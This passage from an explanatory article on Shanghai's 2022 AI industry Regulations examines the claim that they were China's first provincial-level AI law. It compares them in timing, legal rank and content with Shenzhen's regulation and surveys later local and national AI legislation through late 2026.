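It is less clear what the list did for AI companies. Under Article 46, government bodies and state-owned companies are to take the lead in putting the list into practice and to buy safe and reliable AI products. But the 2023 list does not assign any application to a particular buyer, and it has no budget or timetable. The commission also includes "intelligent differentiated pricing" among the uses of AI in financial marketing, which is in tension with the ban on algorithmic price discrimination in Article 67. The list does not distinguish between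 a bank charging riskier borrowers more interest, which may well be legal, and charging loyal customers more because they are unlikely to leave, which may not be.

Shanghai has also made new rules in a field that Article 50 reserves for pilots in Pudong. In November 2022 the city's legislature adopted a regulation on driverless connected vehicles there, and on 29 June 2023 Pudong's standing committee passed rules on other driverless equipment. An account on the Shanghai Justice Bureau's website links the 2023 rules to a central government policy for Pudong and to Article 33 of the vehicle regulation. The AI Regulations may have helped prepare for both sets of rules, but there is no evidence so far that either was adopted to implement them.

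The original text was still in place in December 2024, when the city government's policy library carried the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress version of 22 September 2022 with no note of any amendment. It is unconfirmed whether the Standing Committee has changed it since.

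## Why the Regulations are called China's first provincial-level AI law

### Where the description comes from

The description was in use before the Regulations passed. On 26 August 2022, after Wu Jincheng of the Economy and Informatization Commission had spoken to journalists, Jin reported that Shanghai was drafting "China's first provincial-level law" to promote AI. Four days later Shenzhen, a technology hub in the southern province of Guangdong, adopted its own AI regulation. Shenzhen's bill had been public since July 2021, so officials in Shanghai could see that they might not be first. The narrower "provincial-level" claim would hold whichever city voted first, because Shenzhen is part of a province. It is unclear whether Wu had this in mind, or whether the wording was Wu's, because Jin paraphrases the remark.

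The day after Shanghai's vote, Xinhua called the regulation "China's first provincial-level one in the AI sector", without mentioning Shenzhen. A day later China Daily called it the first such effort "at the provincial or municipality level". That claim is wrong if "municipality" means any city, because Shenzhen's legislature had passed its regulation three weeks earlier. If the word means only the four cities directly under the central government, which rank as provinces, the claim is the same as Xinhua's.

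### Which city was first

| Step | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Bill before the standing committee | June 2021 | Probably August 2022, unconfirmed |
| Public comment | 14–30 July 2021 | 1 or 2 September to 13 September 2022 |
| Adoption | 30 August 2022 | 22 September 2022 |
| Publication of the adopted text | 5–9 September 2022 | By 27 September 2022 |
| Entry into force | 1 November 2022 | 1 October 2022 |

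Shenzhen adopted its regulation 23 days before Shanghai did, but Shanghai's took effect 31 days earlier because it gave companies only nine days after the vote, compared with two months in Shenzhen. A law normally counts as made when the legislature adopts it, so Shenzhen's regulation is the one that can be called "first" without qualification.

Shenzhen immediately called its own regulation "China's first special legislation for the AI industry" in an official explanation, which CSET translated along with the regulation. Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022) uses nearly the same words. South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub with special guideline* describes it as the country's first local regulation dedicated to boosting AI.

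Sun Yun's column about the Yangpu meeting, published in Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News on 9 September, also describes Shenzhen's regulation as the country's first dedicated legislation on the AI industry (我国首部人工智能产业专项立法). The next sentence discusses Shanghai's own draft, which was then out for comment.

China Justice Observer's *Shanghai Promulgates China's First Local Regulations on AI Industry* (2022) makes the opposite claim. It was published on 31 October, the day before Shenzhen's regulation took effect, when Shanghai's was the only one of the two in force. The headline is therefore defensible if "first" means first to take effect, but the article doesn't give that explanation or mention Shenzhen.

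A reader could also get the order wrong from AGORA, the database that labels the dates laws took effect as dates of enactment. Its entry for the *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) is marked "Enacted 2022-11-01", a month after the date in its entry for Shanghai, so sorting the two by that label puts Shanghai first.

In October 2020 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued a reform plan directing Shenzhen to take the lead in exploring AI, self-driving vehicles, big data and other new fields. The official explanation of Shenzhen's AI regulation cites this plan as a reason for it. There is no evidence that Shanghai or Shenzhen timed its vote to beat the other.

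Shenzhen's legislature changed the text during the 14 months between bill and vote. According to DataGuidance, the July 2021 draft listed five kinds of ethical risk for companies to evaluate, starting with AI whose behaviour goes beyond what people can predict, understand and control. Article 72 of the adopted text still requires a risk assessment, but it covers possible harm to national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights, and no longer explicitly mentions AI getting out of control.

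### Why Shenzhen does not count as provincial-level

The term "provincial-level" is correct because Shanghai ranks as a province. Shenzhen belongs to Guangdong province, so Shenzhen's legislature ranks below the provincial level.

Shenzhen ranks below Shanghai, but its legislative power is no weaker. Its AI regulation is a special economic zone regulation (经济特区法规), which the city passed under powers delegated by the national legislature. Such a regulation must follow the Constitution and the basic principles of national laws and administrative regulations, but within the zone it may depart from individual provisions of those laws and regulations. An ordinary local regulation, such as Shanghai's, may not contradict any provision of them.

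The first article of each text shows the difference. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress based its regulation on the "basic principles" (基本原则) of the relevant laws and administrative regulations, while the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress refers to the laws and administrative regulations themselves. CSET's English version of the Shenzhen text omits "basic principles", so in translation the two cities appear to have legislated on the same legal basis.

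Shenzhen does not seem to have used this freedom much for AI. The official explanation praises zone legislation as a way to run pilots but does not identify any national provision that the city set aside. The boldest clause is probably Article 44, which allows trials of low-risk AI products that meet advanced international standards. It applies only where no national or local standard exists, so it fills a gap in the rules without overriding any of them.

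Shenzhen's standing committee also promulgated its regulation on its own authority, whereas most cities need their province's approval. Suzhou, a large city in Jiangsu province, passed an AI regulation on 1 September 2026 but had to wait for the provincial standing committee to approve it on 30 September, according to the Jiangsu newspaper Xinhua Daily (2026).

The difference in rank matters very little to an AI company, because each regulation applies only within one city. Although Shanghai's is "provincial-level", it covers only Shanghai, not a whole province with many cities.

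### How far each one is a law about AI

The two regulations cover much the same ground. Their definitions of AI and of the AI industry are very close, and in both cities the department in charge is the one responsible for industrial growth. The main differences lie in how they treat risk and ethics:

| Subject | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | Assessment in advance and risk warnings (Art. 66) | Official list and compliance review (Art. 65) |
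| Other AI | Disclosure in advance, tracking afterwards (Art. 66) | Disclosure in advance, official action afterwards if necessary (Art. 65) |
| Ethics committee | Also assesses and supervises how companies follow ethical norms (Art. 65) | Guides and advises; no power over companies (Art. 66) |
| Explaining algorithms that affect the public interest | Duty on providers (Art. 71) | Encouraged (Art. 16) |
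| Penalties | Refers to the Civil Code and other laws (Art. 72) | No fines of its own; departments may waive penalties for minor violations (Art. 65) |

Shenzhen's rules are somewhat stricter on paper. Companies must write ethical norms into their staff codes and training (Article 69), and the city's ethics committee has a supervisory role that Shanghai's lacks. But the industry department runs the committee's daily work, so the body that checks AI companies depends on the department responsible for promoting them. Like Shanghai, Shenzhen did not define high risk and left the details of supervision to the municipal government.

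Shanghai's Regulations go further than Shenzhen's on some specific harms. Their rules on biometric identification and on AI in hiring have no close equivalent in Shenzhen. They also ban discrimination by age and occupation, which are not among Shenzhen's prohibited grounds.

The chapters on governance are a small part of both regulations, with 10 of the 73 articles in Shenzhen's and 7 of the 72 in Shanghai's. Most of the other articles are about research, computing power, data, money, talent and customers for AI companies. "AI industry promotion law" is therefore a more exact name, and is close to the Chinese titles of both regulations. "AI law" suggests a general set of rules on what developers and users of AI may do, which neither city wrote.

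Binding rules of that kind already existed for part of the field. National rules on recommendation algorithms (互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定) took effect in March 2022, half a year before either city voted. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, these rules apply to companies that use algorithms to push online information to people in China, for example in news feeds, short-video apps, search results and online shops. Companies whose algorithms could sway or mobilise the public must file them with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations. Companies may not use a customer's tastes and buying habits to set unreasonably different prices.

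Many online businesses in Shanghai were already under a national ban on algorithmic price discrimination when the city passed its own in Article 67. The national rules come from government departments and cover only online services, so they do not disprove Shanghai's claim to the first provincial-level regulation on the AI industry. However, China already had some regulation of AI before the two cities acted.

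The description has to specify AI because other provincial-level legislatures had already passed laws on digital technology. The Jiangsu Provincial People's Congress, for example, adopted a regulation to promote the digital economy on 31 May 2022. It covers data, digital infrastructure and the digitalisation of industry and government, but is not specific to AI. No provincial-level regulation devoted to AI is known from before September 2022.

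### "Law", and whether China now has a national one

Shanghai's act is a local regulation, not a law (法律) in the strict Chinese sense, and both Xinhua and China Daily called it a regulation. Jin used the word "law" in the English report of August 2022. The word is acceptable in the everyday sense of a binding act passed by a legislature, as long as nobody mistakes the act for national law.

China had no national AI law as of early November 2026. Qin (2026), in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, reported on 4 November that the country still lacked unified AI legislation. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, as well as promising legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Qin gives no date for any of it. The national standing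 committee's session ended on 6 November. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists new laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no AI law.

The closest provision in national law is a single article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law. According to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025), legislators added it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

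A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote an unofficial draft of a full national AI law, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It would create a national AI office and a "negative list" of AI products and services that nobody could develop or provide without a permit. Neither Shanghai's nor Shenzhen's regulations contain anything so restrictive, but the draft's chapter on supporting AI is close to both. One passage encourages universities and companies to build computing infrastructure, open-source platforms and open-source communities, almost exactly as Article 34 of Shenzhen's regulation does. Another promotes public computing platforms, as Shanghai's regulations do. The research group may well have borrowed from both cities.

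### Local AI legislation since 2022

Other cities have legislated since, often with a carefully qualified "first" of their own:

- Hangzhou adopted a regulation on robots with AI in December 2025. The city's website announced it as *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* (2025).
- Chengdu's AI industry measures took effect on 1 September 2026 as the first AI rules issued by a local government without a vote of the legislature, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026).
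- Suzhou's regulation took effect on 1 December 2026. Xinhua Daily called it the first AI regulation from a prefecture-level city, the rank below Shenzhen's.

Chengdu chose a government rule rather than a local regulation. A city official told Science and Technology Daily that a rule is quicker to make and easier to adjust as the technology changes. Chengdu wants to test its measures first and may turn them into a local regulation after two years. Shanghai went straight to a regulation and left many of the details to later lists and procedures.

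More cities are preparing AI regulations. Nanjing's standing committee gave an AI bill its first reading in June 2026, and Guangzhou published a revised draft for comment in August. Xiamen, which like Shenzhen has a special economic zone, began deliberating a bill the same month. Xiamen Daily (2026) quotes a member of the city's congress who justified the bill partly by the zone's freedom to try things first.

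No other province or centrally governed municipality appears to have adopted a general AI regulation by the end of November 2026, though one could have gone unnoticed among the mainland's 31 provincial-level legislatures. Chongqing, also a centrally governed municipality, has a regulation on intelligent connected vehicles that took effect on 1 November 2026, according to 华龙网's *《重庆市智能网联汽车发展促进条例》11月1日起施行 支持建设创新载体和算力平台* (2026), but it covers only one use of AI.

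Beijing planned to write an AI industry regulation in 2026, according to gmt8press' *In 2026, Beijing plans to enact regulations* (2026). The bill does not seem to have got far. Beijing Daily's (2026) reports on the standing committee's July, September and late November meetings do not list it.

Jiangsu is the furthest along. Its standing committee gave a provincial AI bill a first reading on 29 July 2026. Xinhua Daily reported that the drafters, with no national law to follow, drew on Shanghai, Shenzhen and other places to define the AI industry. The definition given in the newspaper starts from the hardware and software involved in developing and applying AI technology, and it matches Article 2 of Shanghai's regulation almost word for word.

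Jiangsu is taking far longer than Shanghai did. It invited public comment on AI industry issues for 79 days, from 14 August to 31 October, compared with 12 or 13 days in Shanghai. According to Yangtse Evening Post (2026), Jiangsu planned a second reading for November and, unlike Shanghai, a vote at the full congress in early 2027.
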